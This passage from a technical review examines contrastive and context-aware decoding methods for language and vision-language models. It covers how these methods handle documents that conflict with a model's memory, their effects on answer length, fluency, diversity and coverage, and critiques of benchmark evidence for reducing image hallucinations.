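Lee and colleagues independently tested NWCAD and found almost no effect. Averaged over six models, it gained 0.3 points over ordinary sampling on passages that contradict common knowledge and 0.1 on unaltered ones. They had retuned the divergence threshold to get these gains. At the recommended value of 0.3, the scores fell by 0.1 and 0.6. With Qwen3-8B, the contrastive branch handled at most 0.5% of steps on any task. However, their tests always counted the passage's answer as right, so they don't measure protection against distractors.

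### Whether the context should always win

Methods like ARR and NWCAD assume that the reader wants the true answer. In many uses, the output should follow the document even if the document is false. A summary of a mistaken news report should give the content of that report. A tenant who asks what notice period a lease requires needs the period in that lease, not the usual one. If the model silently corrects a document, it also hides the error from anyone checking for errors.

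Lee and colleagues hold that a model should base its answer on the passage, even when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Zhou and colleagues likewise want DCRD's answers to follow the current context instead of outdated or mistaken memory. But Lee and colleagues add that anyone who applies their method should assess how reliable the sources are, because a passage can support a false answer.

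*HealthContradict* (2025), a test with biomedical questions, provides some evidence that models are more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory despite a correct document than to abandon a right answer because of a false one, though neither failure was rare. False documents misled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 58.7% of cases, and a version of that model trained on biomedical text in 31.9%.

A genuine document can be wrong because it is old, and someone who asks a medical question usually wants the current answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had changed, such as the routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. When given an outdated document, a Llama model got 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, and a Qwen model got 37% wrong.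 With an instruction to follow the document, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the questions correctly from memory, but outdated documents made it change 74 of its 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones.

CAD would tend to make this worse, because an outdated document raises the probability of the outdated answer. But models still need documents to learn that an answer has changed, and those in the study followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. When given the date the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases tested. Giving it only the dates of the document and the question had little effect.

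Instructions can have a larger effect than most decoding rules on whether a model follows the context or its own knowledge, and they also work for models whose probabilities are not available. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models false passages about events the models should have known from training. One prompt asked for the answer the model believed to be correct. Another told it to check the passage's reliability and then answer from the passage or abstain. Models adopted the false answer more often under the second prompt because it gave priority to the passage. The rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's knowledge restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the lost answers and changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point.

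A system can also report both answers. Pham Van and Tran have the model write down what it can recall from memory before it answers, then state what the context contains, what its memory contains and whether the two conflict. If the task needs a single answer, a small classifier picks one, using the operator's estimate of π. In the 267 GRACE cases with a false context and a correct memory, this method raised the share of right answers to 32.2%, while 16.5% were wrong. The method takes 5 to 6 seconds per question and depends on the model having useful information in memory. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, most of which Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got wrong from memory, the system's correct answers exceeded its wrong ones by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt with the legal text.

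## Where fluency, length and coverage suffer

Much of a good answer is predictable without the document. "Of" usually follows "University", "Goldsmith" often follows "Zac", and a short answer usually ends after the name it gives. The context-free run predicts all of this, so CAD can add very little to the scores of these tokens, but a great deal to the score of a token that hardly ever occurs without the document.

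The difference comes from a ceiling on the ratio between the runs. No probability exceeds 1, so

p_c(y) / p_0(y) ≤ 1 / p_0(y)

If the context-free run gives "of" a probability of 0.9 after "University", the ratio of its with-context probability to its context-free probability can't exceed 1.11, however well the word fits. A token with a context-free probability of one in a million can have a ratio of up to a million. If the with-context run gives "of" 0.95 and this rare token 0.001, then at α = 1 the weight of "of" before rescaling is 0.95 × 1.06, or about 1, and the rare token's weight is 0.001 × 1,000, also 1. Sampling would pick the two about equally often, although the with-context run gave "of" 950 times the probability of the rare token.

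This ceiling applies to tokens that supply grammar, complete a name, end an answer or state common knowledge. The error depends on which token has the higher ratio. That token may be noise, as in the earlier worked example, or it may end the answer or continue it.

### Running on and stopping short

A model ends its answer by producing a stop token, which competes with ordinary words at every step. Let ℓ_c be the log-odds of one continuing word against the stop token in the with-context run, and ℓ_0 the same quantity in the context-free run. Rearranging the formula for log-odds at exponent w gives

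ℓ(w) = ℓ_c + (w − 1) · (ℓ_c − ℓ_0)

Jiang and colleagues derive this as a corollary of their reversal formula. If the passage made continuing more likely relative to stopping, the last bracket is positive and raising w makes the model more likely to go on; otherwise, if the passage made stopping more likely, raising w makes the model more likely to end early. The shift grows in proportion to w − 1 and has no upper limit.

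The probabilities in this table are invented, but the answers are ones that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Text so far | Next word | p_c, word | p_c, stop | p_0, word | p_0, stop | Choice flips at α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | has | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Greenland | shark | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

In the first row, the passage contains a sentence about Sudan's pyramids that the model could copy, so "has" is six times as likely with the passage as without it. Ordinary greedy decoding stops after "Sudan", while CAD at α = 0.5 continues. In the second row, "shark" is nearly certain even without the passage in an answer that begins with "Greenland", so its ratio is below 1, and CAD at α = 0.5 ends the answer after "Greenland".

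The effect builds up in longer texts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of stopping at the end of each sentence, so that its summaries average 3.3 sentences. If the odds of continuing are twice as high with the article as without it, CAD at α = 1 doubles them again. The chance of stopping falls to 18% and the average summary grows to 5.7 sentences. (This treats all the ways of continuing as one token.)

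### Three models, three failures

In the agreement group of TriState-Bench, the model's memory and the passage are both right, so any loss there damages an answer the model could have given anyway. When Jiang and colleagues varied w on this group, three base models each failed in a different way.

| Model | Failure at high w | Exact match, w = 0.75 | w = 1 | w = 2 | F1, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
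| Llama3-8B | runs on | 81.8 | 64.8 | 21.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | stops early | 87.0 | 86.0 | 36.3 | 56.2 |
| Mistral-7B | filler | 80.8 | 82.8 | 25.0 | 27.5 |

Llama3-8B gave the right answer and then kept copying the passage, as in the "Sudan" example. Qwen2.5-7B cut names short, giving "Greenland" for "Greenland shark", "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming" and "Sargasso" for "Sargasso Sea". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores, a copyright notice from a homework website, or just the word "Instructions:".

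F1 gives partial credit, which helps separate these failures. If every exact match has an F1 of 100, the remaining answers at w = 2 average 21 for Llama3-8B, 31 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3 for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's inexact answers therefore shared almost no words with the correct ones. A correct two-word answer inside a 17-word sentence would score about 21, which fits the account of Llama3-8B writing past the answer. Qwen2.5-7B's average is too low to be explained only by answers that stopped a word early, since the first word of a two-word name scores 67. Many of its answers must have stopped in the middle of a word or gone wrong in some other way.

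CAD accounts for only part of Llama3-8B's 60-point fall. The model lost 17 of those points between w = 0.75 and w = 1, where the rule either mixes the two runs (w < 1) or uses the with-context run alone (w = 1). Without any passage it scored 91.0. So the passage itself makes this model more likely to run on, and a w above 1 worsens a fault that ordinary decoding already has.

Mistral-7B's scores, by contrast, hold up at w = 1.25 and then collapse over the next three steps. A noise token would cause this kind of delayed fall, as in the four-token example, and the CAD rule that Jiang and colleagues tested has no plausibility cut-off to remove such tokens.

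The paper's explanation of the length failures contradicts its own formula. It attributes Qwen2.5-7B's early stopping to a high probability of stopping in the context-free run, and Llama3-8B's overrun to a low one. But the rule divides by the context-free probability p_0, so a high context-free probability of stopping makes the answer longer. By the formula, Qwen2.5-7B stops early because its context-free run assigns stopping a lower probability than its with-context run does, and Llama3-8B overruns because its context-free run assigns stopping a higher one.

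The formula guarantees only that extrapolation changes the odds, and the change may sometimes be useful. They also conclude that extrapolation must degrade the text, which does not follow. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which answers in full sentences, scored slightly higher on NQ with CAD, perhaps because some of its answers ended sooner.

Instruction tuning doesn't generally prevent the damage. On questions where the model's memory and the passage agree, CAD at α = 1 lowered exact match from 89.8% to 53.3% for the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, from 80.0% to 59.3% for Mistral-7B, and from 73.0% to 25.2% for the chat version of Llama2-13B.

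### Older signs of the same cost

Van der Poel and colleagues' 2022 work on summaries suggested that subtracting the context-free model's score at every token lowers quality more than necessary. When they subtracted it only at uncertain steps, ROUGE-L fell by 0.977%, against 3.13% for pure PMI. This fits the ceiling argument, because a summariser is usually confident when grammar or a half-finished name determines the next token, and the entropy threshold prevents subtraction at those steps.

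These figures are weak evidence about fluency, though, because ROUGE-L doesn't measure it and van der Poel and colleagues ran no human evaluation. The smaller loss also seems to come from the weaker of their two summarisers, since BART's ROUGE-L was the same to three decimal places. They describe even the largest change as within the margin of error.

Sanchez and colleagues applied guidance to WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B while the models solved word problems step by step. A small increase in w raised both accuracy and the share of outputs that ended in a readable answer. At high values of w, most outputs still ended in a readable answer but fewer of the answers were right, so a check of the output's form would miss the drop in accuracy.

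They don't identify what causes the errors, but one cause may be the ceiling on the ratio between a token's probability with the problem and without it. Once a model has written "12 + 15 =", it can predict "27" without seeing the problem, so the ratio for "27" is close to 1. A number that appears in the problem can have a much higher ratio, and a strong enough subtraction will make the model write that number instead of the sum.

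Their study of chatbot instructions found a similar effect. Guidance reinforced the edited instruction but not the user's message, which was in both prompts. In 611 votes from 71 people, relevance to the user's message held up at w = 3 but declined from w = 4 onwards.

### Less variety

Sanchez and colleagues also found that guidance lowered the average entropy of Falcon-7B's next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7 over 32,902 prompts. If they used natural logarithms, that is like going from a choice among 221 equally likely tokens to a choice among 110. Only about half of the tokens in the smallest set holding 90% of the probability were the same with and without guidance. Guidance therefore did more than lower the temperature, which never changes the order of the tokens.

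Entropy usually falls, but not always. In the four-token Argentina example, CAD at α = 0.5 raises entropy slightly, from 0.98 to 1.04, because it makes "Three" more probable than "Two" and increases the noise token's probability.

The lost variety hurts performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with automatic checks. A model can be scored on a single attempt at each task or on many attempts, where a task counts as solved if any attempt passes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by CodeGen-350M, a small programming model, at a temperature of 0.2.

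| w | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 20.1 |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 17.6 |

Mild guidance slightly raised the share of tasks solved with one attempt but lowered it with 100. With guidance, the model failed every attempt at many tasks that it had occasionally solved without it. The differences are small, given that one task is worth 0.6 points. The printed results for the two larger CodeGen models are identical, so one set is probably a copy of the other, but they also show a loss at 100 attempts for every w above 1.

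Less variety is a drawback for anyone who generates many candidates and picks the best, or who wants several different summaries of an article, though it may be welcome for a single factual answer.

### What the output leaves out

Coverage can mean how much of the source's important content appears in the output. CAD could reduce it by changing which facts the model selects. Suppose an article reports that a storm flooded hundreds of homes and blew the roof off a museum. After the opening "A storm has", the context-free run already assigns flooded homes a high probability, so the museum damage gets the higher PMI. A summary that mentions only the museum would be faithful to the article but miss the main news.

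The usual faithfulness scores can't detect omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omitted fact, unlike a hallucinated claim, leaves nothing in the output to check. Scores such as FactCC and AlignScore mainly test whether the source supports what the summary contains, so a summary can score higher by containing less.

The method in *COVERAGE-TRACE* resembles CAD's contrast, but it tests a finished summary one fact at a time. It alters the source to remove one fact, then measures how much the model's probability for the summary drops. The drop should be larger if the summary includes the fact. With Falcon-7B, combining several such alterations gave an AUROC of 0.825 for detecting omissions, against 0.640 for the best text-only method. The signal became much weaker when the researchers paraphrased the material, so it depends partly on shared wording. *COVERAGE-TRACE* doesn't test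 summaries generated with CAD.

Researchers have hardly measured coverage under CAD. The available evidence is indirect:

- van der Poel and colleagues report the recall part of BERTScore, which estimates how much of the human-written summary's meaning the output matches. It stayed at 0.917 for BART and went from 0.886 to 0.885 for the small transformer. But the references are single sentences, and the rule was active at only some of the steps.
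- In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests on long answers, every quality score fell slightly under CAD, and some of those scores count the expected claims that an answer includes.
- Xu reports ROUGE as F1, which combines recall with precision. On the query-focused Debatepedia summaries, most of the fall in ROUGE-L had already happened at a strength of 0.15, but F1 can't tell missing content from different wording.

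A higher AlignScore or FactKB score is therefore not enough to call a summary better, although this evidence doesn't prove that CAD drops important facts.

### Useful knowledge from outside the source

A reply can also leave out knowledge that isn't in the document. This is intended for a strict summary, but a conversational reply may need words, examples or background from the model's training.

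Collaborative Decoding, or CoDe, tries to keep some of that. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, designed it for chat systems that receive a piece of text to draw on. It uses the same two runs as CAD but mixes them, with an exponent that always stays below 1:

w = δ · C_c / (C_0 + δ · C_c)

C_c and C_0 are the confidences of the with-context and context-free runs. Each is the square root of the run's top probability divided by its entropy, with a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The factor δ is 3 · exp(JSD), so the weight moves towards the document when the runs disagree. The value 3 worked best in a 2025 version of the paper. If the two runs are identical, w is 0.75.

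Mixing in the context-free run would by itself make the text less faithful, so a second stage rescores the most likely candidates:

0.4 · q(y) + 0.3 · (similarity + attention)

q is the mixed probability. Similarity is how closely the model's internal representation of the candidate matches that of any token in the document, and attention is the strongest attention weight between the candidate and the document. The weights 0.4 and 0.3 follow from the best setting in the 2025 version.

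The main test was FaithDial, a set of conversations in which each reply should be based on a supplied source text. Diversity counts distinct words and phrases, and coherence measures how well the reply fits the conversation. Creative use is higher for replies that take words from the source without copying long stretches. Its formula includes coverage, which here means the share of the reply that comes from the source, not the share of the source that appears in the reply. A judge model rated whether replies were faithful to the source. These are the results for Llama2-7B-chat.

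| Decoding | Diversity | Coherence | Creative use | Faithful replies, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 86.9 |
| Top-p sampling | 35.6 | 57.2 | 34.3 | 79.7 |
| CAD | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 90.4 |
| CoDe | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 90.8 |

CAD made replies more faithful than greedy decoding did, but also more repetitive, less relevant to the conversation and closer to copying. It scored below greedy decoding on all three measures of expression for each of the six models tested. For the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered these scores without raising the share of faithful replies, which stayed at 91.9%.

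People noticed the copying too. Five annotators compared replies to 200 FaithDial prompts. For creativity, they preferred CoDe's replies 5.5 times as often as CAD's, but only 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding's. This suggests that CAD's replies seemed less creative than greedy ones, although every pair included CoDe, so the two were never compared directly. Human ratings of this kind are rare for CAD, and human ratings of its summaries' fluency seem to be even rarer.

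CoDe's gain in faithfulness comes from its rescoring rather than from mixing in the context-free run. When Yang and colleagues removed the context-free run and kept the rescoring, the share of faithful replies didn't change, and diversity fell only from 35.2 to 34.7 and creative use from 29.9 to 27.3. When they removed the rescoring instead, the share of faithful replies fell from 90.8% to 85.5%, which is below greedy decoding's share, while diversity rose slightly to 35.6. Either part alone keeps diversity well above greedy decoding's 31.4.

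CoDe also nearly matched CAD on NQ-Swap, where the document should override the model's prior knowledge. It scored 31.6%, against 31.9% for CAD and 26.3% for greedy decoding. On a summarisation test from the hallucination benchmark HaluEval, CAD had the best ROUGE-L, with 22.9 against 22.4 for CoDe and 20.4 for greedy decoding, so the losses in conversation don't carry over to every task.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to define a good reply. A user asks for some of Madonna's famous songs, but the supplied text lists only albums. CAD's reply copies the text. CoDe's reply is friendlier and ends with a question to the user, but it also lists albums. Greedy decoding names "Material Girl", which answers the question better, but Yang and colleagues count its reply as unfaithful because the text doesn't support it.

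### Which setting eases which symptom

Lowering α reduces all of these problems but weakens the correction where the document contradicts the model's memory. Some of these problems also have more specific remedies.

| Symptom | Setting to try |
|---|---|
| Filler, underscores, scraps of web pages | Plausibility cut-off, starting at β = 0.1 |
| Broken grammar or wrong sums at confident steps | An entropy threshold, or the same cut-off |
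| Answers that run on or stop early | Lower α, or leave the stop decision to the with-context run |
| Samples that are too alike | Temperature of 1 + α, with the cut-off on |
| Replies that copy the document | w at or below 1, as in CoDe |
| Missing content | No tested setting; compare recall at several values of α |

The cut-off does little to prevent problems with length. In the "Sudan" and "Greenland" examples, the less likely option has between a quarter and a half of the top token's probability, so β = 0.1 keeps it. Raising β enough to remove it would also remove many of the corrections CAD is meant to make.

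A more direct remedy follows from the formula but appears to be untested. At each step, the program would end the answer if the stop token ranks highest in the with-context run. Otherwise, it would exclude the stop token and apply CAD to the remaining tokens. In the two examples, this gives "Sudan" and "Greenland shark" at α = 0.5. It wouldn't help Llama3-8B where ordinary decoding already continues past the answer. For that problem, a w of 0.75 worked better on the questions where memory and passage agree, and a prompt that asks for only the name might also help.

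## When the context is an image

A vision-language model describes pictures or answers questions about them. An image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens (576 in LLaVA-1.5), which a language model processes along with the instruction. The picture is the context and the instruction is the query, so CAD's formula applies unchanged.

Much of the prior consists of associations between objects that usually occur together. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted such pairs in COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. A person appears in 90% of the photographs that contain a backpack, and a dining table in 62% of those that contain a knife. A model that has just mentioned a knife may therefore add a table that isn't there. As *MAD* (2026) describes it, contrastive decoding is used in the hope that words the picture supports will lose much of their score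 when the picture is degraded or missing, while hallucinated words will keep theirs.

### Removing the picture

Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, do the context-free run without an image. In their kitchen example, the model ranks "fridge", a word it associates with kitchens, above "toaster", even though the image shows a toaster and no fridge. Their method, M3ID, ranks "toaster" higher.

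M3ID subtracts more as the caption gets longer. When LLaVA described COCO photographs, its predictions with and without the picture grew more alike with each token, and nonexistent objects became more frequent. Favero and colleagues conclude that the model gradually forgets the picture. They treat its prediction at token t as a mixture of the prior and an ideal prediction p* that forgets nothing:

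log p_c = e^(−λt) · log p* + (1 − e^(−λt)) · log p_0

Solving for p* gives

log p* = log p_0 + e^(λt) · (log p_c − log p_0)

M3ID uses the same family of rules as before, with w = e^(λt). With the recommended λ of 0.02, w is 1.2 at the tenth token, 2 at the 35th and 7.4 at the 100th. Such a large exponent would ruin the grammar, so M3ID leaves the prediction unchanged whenever the top token has a probability of at least 0.3.

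Besides forgetting, another possible reason the runs converge is that the image-free run also receives the caption so far, which contains more and more information about the picture, just as "Zac" in a summary makes "Goldsmith" easy to predict. Favero and colleagues accept that some of the convergence may be harmless.

They measured errors with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with COCO's labels. CHAIR-S is the percentage of captions that name at least one absent object, and CHAIR-I is the percentage of all named objects that are absent. A model can improve both by saying less, so they also reported coverage, the percentage of labelled objects that the caption mentions. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA.

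| Decoding | Short captions, CHAIR-S | Coverage | Detailed captions, CHAIR-S | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 0.2 | 17.5 | 53.3 | 35.6 | 71.1 |
| Image-free contrast, fixed strength | 14.8 | 55.2 | 33.7 | 69.9 |
| M3ID | 13.8 | 55.1 | 28.8 | 67.4 |

The middle row is CAD with a plausibility cut-off. On short captions, it achieves about three quarters of M3ID's improvement. The growing exponent adds more improvement on detailed captions, but it also reduces coverage there. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the fixed strength achieves most of the improvement on both kinds of caption.

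Strengthening the subtraction made the captions leave out obvious things. At λ = 0.1, coverage of short captions fell to 45.5% and CHAIR-S rose back to 16.3. One caption described a dog on a leash without the man beside it, presumably because a leash already suggests a person. Another left out the van that dominated the picture. Researchers have hardly measured this loss of coverage for text. When Favero and colleagues also applied the subtraction at every token, the captions broke down into random fragments, some in Cyrillic.

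### Adding noise instead

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which keeps the picture in the second run but covers it with random noise. The noise is meant to make the picture barely recognizable, so that the model falls back on its prior. VCD uses the CAD formula, usually with α = 1 and a plausibility cut-off of β = 0.1.

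Several related methods degrade the second run in other ways. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) leaves the picture intact but tells the model that it is a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the visual tokens that receive the least attention, while AvisC keeps only those that receive unusually high attention. The survey by Wang and colleagues also lists ConVis, which uses an image generator to redraw the picture from a hallucinated caption.

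The usual test for these methods is POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions name an object that is in the image, and the other half name one that is not. The absent objects are random, popular (common in the dataset) or adversarial (often found with objects in the image).

The original VCD results already showed a worrying shift toward answering yes. On one set of adversarial questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.1%. It also raised recall, the share of present objects the model said yes to, from 79.2% to 88.8%, but lowered precision, the share of its yes answers that were correct, from 73.2% to 70.8%. Together, the recall and precision figures imply that the share of questions it answered yes to rose from 54% to 63%.

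### A shift towards "yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that this shift explains much of VCD's success. They first removed randomness by using greedy decoding throughout. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent. GQA is a second collection of photographs.

| Questions | Measure | Greedy | VCD | Noisy picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Accuracy | 87.1 | 88.6 | 76.7 |
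| COCO, random | Yes answers | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.2 |
| GQA, adversarial | Accuracy | 80.9 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| GQA, adversarial | Yes answers | 54.0 | 63.3 | 41.3 |

VCD helped where the model had answered "yes" too rarely and hurt where it had already answered "yes" too often. As the last column shows, noise mostly made the model miss things and answer "no", although it was meant to make the model hallucinate. Because the noisy run favours "no", subtracting it pushes the answer towards "yes".

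Yin and colleagues then tried two crude ways to get more yes answers. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to yes whenever the two probabilities were close. On the random COCO questions, these scored 87.6% and 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD. This doesn't prove that VCD works in the same way, but it makes a higher POPE score poor evidence of better grounding.

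Their second explanation concerns sampling, the baseline for many of the reported gains. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling gets it wrong about one time in eleven. A cut-off of β = 0.1 removes every token below 9.12%, a tenth of the top probability. This eliminates "yes" and makes the answer always right, without any subtraction.

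To measure the cut-off's effect, they sampled with the cut-off alone. On GQA, VCD raised accuracy over plain sampling by an average of 2.0 points across three models and the three kinds of question, and the cut-off alone raised it by 1.4. So the cut-off accounts for about 70% of the gain, less than the "nearly all" that Yin and colleagues claim. But greedy decoding beat both by a wide margin. On GQA's random questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.8% with sampling, 86.6% with sampled VCD and 89.4% with greedy decoding.

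Captions have no yes-or-no balance to correct, and VCD made them worse. With greedy decoding throughout, it raised the share of captions naming an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%. In *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also found small losses on general tests, such as a drop from 34.6% to 33.1% on university-level problems with pictures. They suspect that handmade noise doesn't resemble real hallucinations, so they train the second run on hallucinated answers instead.

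### Testing what the subtraction targets

Yin and colleagues looked only at outputs. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues asked whether the subtraction distinguishes hallucinations from correct answers. From 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs, they selected those that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes". About 260 of these answers were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. A useful subtraction should make "yes" less likely for the hallucinations without affecting the correct answers.

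They measured the separation as the probability that a random hallucinated "yes" gets pushed further from "yes" than a random correct one. For VCD it was 0.523 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.55), where 0.5 is chance, and VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes". ICD reached 0.639 and SID 0.691, but on average SID pushed both groups towards "yes", with a smaller push for the hallucinations. ICD's average pushes on the two groups differed by 0.11 in log-odds, compared with the 3.16 by which the model typically favored its answer.

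A weak result could mean that the test isn't sensitive enough, so Bendre and colleagues built an artificial correction from the model's internal signals about whether the object was present. This correction scored 0.885, which shows that the test can detect a selective correction.

They also replaced the subtraction with a constant added to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. The best constant, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for VCD and 85.89% for SID. They chose the constant on the same questions they tested it on, which inflates its accuracy slightly, although one number can't overfit 9,000 answers by much. A second comparison avoided this problem by applying each method's average shift in the log-odds to every question. This raised VCD's accuracy to 86.48% and SID's to 86.43%, and lowered ICD's by only 0.11 points. So for VCD and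 SID, the part of the correction that depended on the picture made the answers worse.

The caption experiments tested the methods on 500 COCO photographs with two newer models. The table shows the percentage of detailed captions that mention at least one object absent from the photograph. VCD and SID use sampling with the usual cut-off.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
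| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding comes out best for every model, but the fairest comparison for VCD is the row with the cut-off alone, because the two differ only in the subtraction. Adding VCD's subtraction increased the share of faulty captions by about 4 to 5 points for all three models. (With 500 captions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so SID's small deficit against greedy decoding on LLaVA could be chance.)

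In the last control, Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustments to the logits with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The share of faulty captions fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. Doing the same with SID's adjustments lowered the share from 51.8% to 51.5%.

One of their arguments is weaker because it relies on a biased sample. They report that the subtraction raised the scores of hallucinated objects in the captions more often than it lowered them, but a token whose score is raised is more likely to end up in the caption. Among the ten leading candidates at each step, whether chosen or not, SID showed the intended pattern on LLaVA, raising the scores of 58.7% of real objects and only 38.8% of hallucinated ones. VCD still showed almost no difference, at 53.3% and 49.7%.

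### Second runs that do favour the right object

Chen, Li and colleagues came closest to a reply in November 2026. They agree that the usual scores mix up several effects, but not that every kind of contrast is useless. They gave models 2,000 photographs, each with a list of five objects of which only one was present, and checked whether the subtraction raised the present object by more than the average absent one. In the terms used for text, this tests whether the right answer has the higher PMI. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B without a cut-off.

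| Decoding | Subtraction favours the right object, % | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

VCD's subtraction favoured the wrong objects more often than the right one, which confirms the critics' finding by a different method. ICD and AvisC look far better and improve further at a higher strength.

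These gains still need to be compared with a greedy baseline, because the comparison uses sampling at a temperature of 1. As with text, subtracting even a flat second run sharpens the distribution. Here, that subtraction would count as favouring the right object whenever the object already scored above the average of the others in the ordinary run. ICD's success also depends on the model. With InstructBLIP-13B, it favoured the right object on only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

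AvisC's high score for choosing between two objects did not carry over to captions either. On AMBER, another captioning benchmark, 48.0% of its captions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for ordinary sampling and 39.0% for SID. Chen, Li and colleagues trace part of AvisC's problem to what its captions say early on. When they let ordinary decoding continue from an opening that AvisC had written, the hallucination rate in the continuation was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% after an ordinary opening.

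### With no picture in the second run

Neither critique tested M3ID or any other image-free contrast, and *CONCOR* leaves it out too. This matters because the critics' explanation depends on what image information the second run has. Evidence that appears in both runs cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Bendre and colleagues found that a simple classifier could still tell from the second run's internal state whether the object was present, with an AUROC of 0.94 for ICD, 0.80 for SID and 0.78 for VCD. Cancellation fits ICD best, since its second run has the whole image. VCD's noise destroys more of the evidence, so cancellation is probably only part of the explanation there.

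An image-free run can't cancel the evidence in this way. On a POPE question it has nothing to go on except the question, so its log-odds for "yes", ℓ_0, are the same for every picture. With ℓ_c for the run that has the picture, the rule answers yes if

w · ℓ_c − (w − 1) · ℓ_0 > 0, or ℓ_c > ℓ_0 · (w − 1) / w

Suppose ℓ_0 is 2.2 for a dining table and −1 for a toaster. At w = 2, the log-odds with the image must exceed 1.1 to confirm a table but only −0.5 to confirm a toaster. So image-free contrast also moves the threshold for "yes", but by a different amount for each object, depending on how likely the model rates that object without the image. That could remove tables the model reports only because they are likely. It would also reject a real table that the model detected only weakly, and it adds no information about the image beyond what the ordinary run had.

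The separation test would need care here too. If the model is more confident in its correct yes answers than in its hallucinated ones, an image-free subtraction will score above 0.5 because it includes ℓ_c. A better control would compare it with subtracting the same constant for every object.

M3ID's own POPE results don't settle the question. The older LLaVA models that Favero and colleagues used answered yes far too often, and M3ID reduced the share of yes answers, whereas VCD increased it for LLaVA-1.5. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 83.7% to 61.8% and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 77.5%. Since the correct answer is yes for half the questions, these figures imply that yes answers fell from about 70% to 34% for absent objects and from 97.5% to 89% for present ones. Lowering the score for yes by a constant amount on every question might have had much the same effect.

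The caption results are more encouraging. Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 is close to greedy decoding, so randomness can explain less of the improvement than in the VCD tests. On short captions, the 7-billion-parameter model also made fewer errors while mentioning slightly more of the objects. But Favero and colleagues include no greedy baseline, and their models date from 2023.

Even a clean image-free run could only correct errors that come from the prior. Yin and colleagues describe a model that wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As they added noise to the picture, the model's count fell to three, two and then none, but VCD still answered four. They attribute the error to a failure to connect the word "uncut" to the picture. If the wrong answer comes from the model's reading of the picture, the subtraction favours that answer, as it does when a model misreads a document.

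Researchers continue to build on the image-free idea. *Watch Closely* (2025) uses a blank picture in the second run, and *CRoPS* (2026) adds a run that lacks both the picture and key parts of the text. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) instead estimates the prior from the model's early layers, before much of the picture's information has reached the text, and subtracts this prior when it conflicts with the prediction based on the picture. Greedy decoding, the cut-off alone, a constant and random noise would be easy controls to run for all three.
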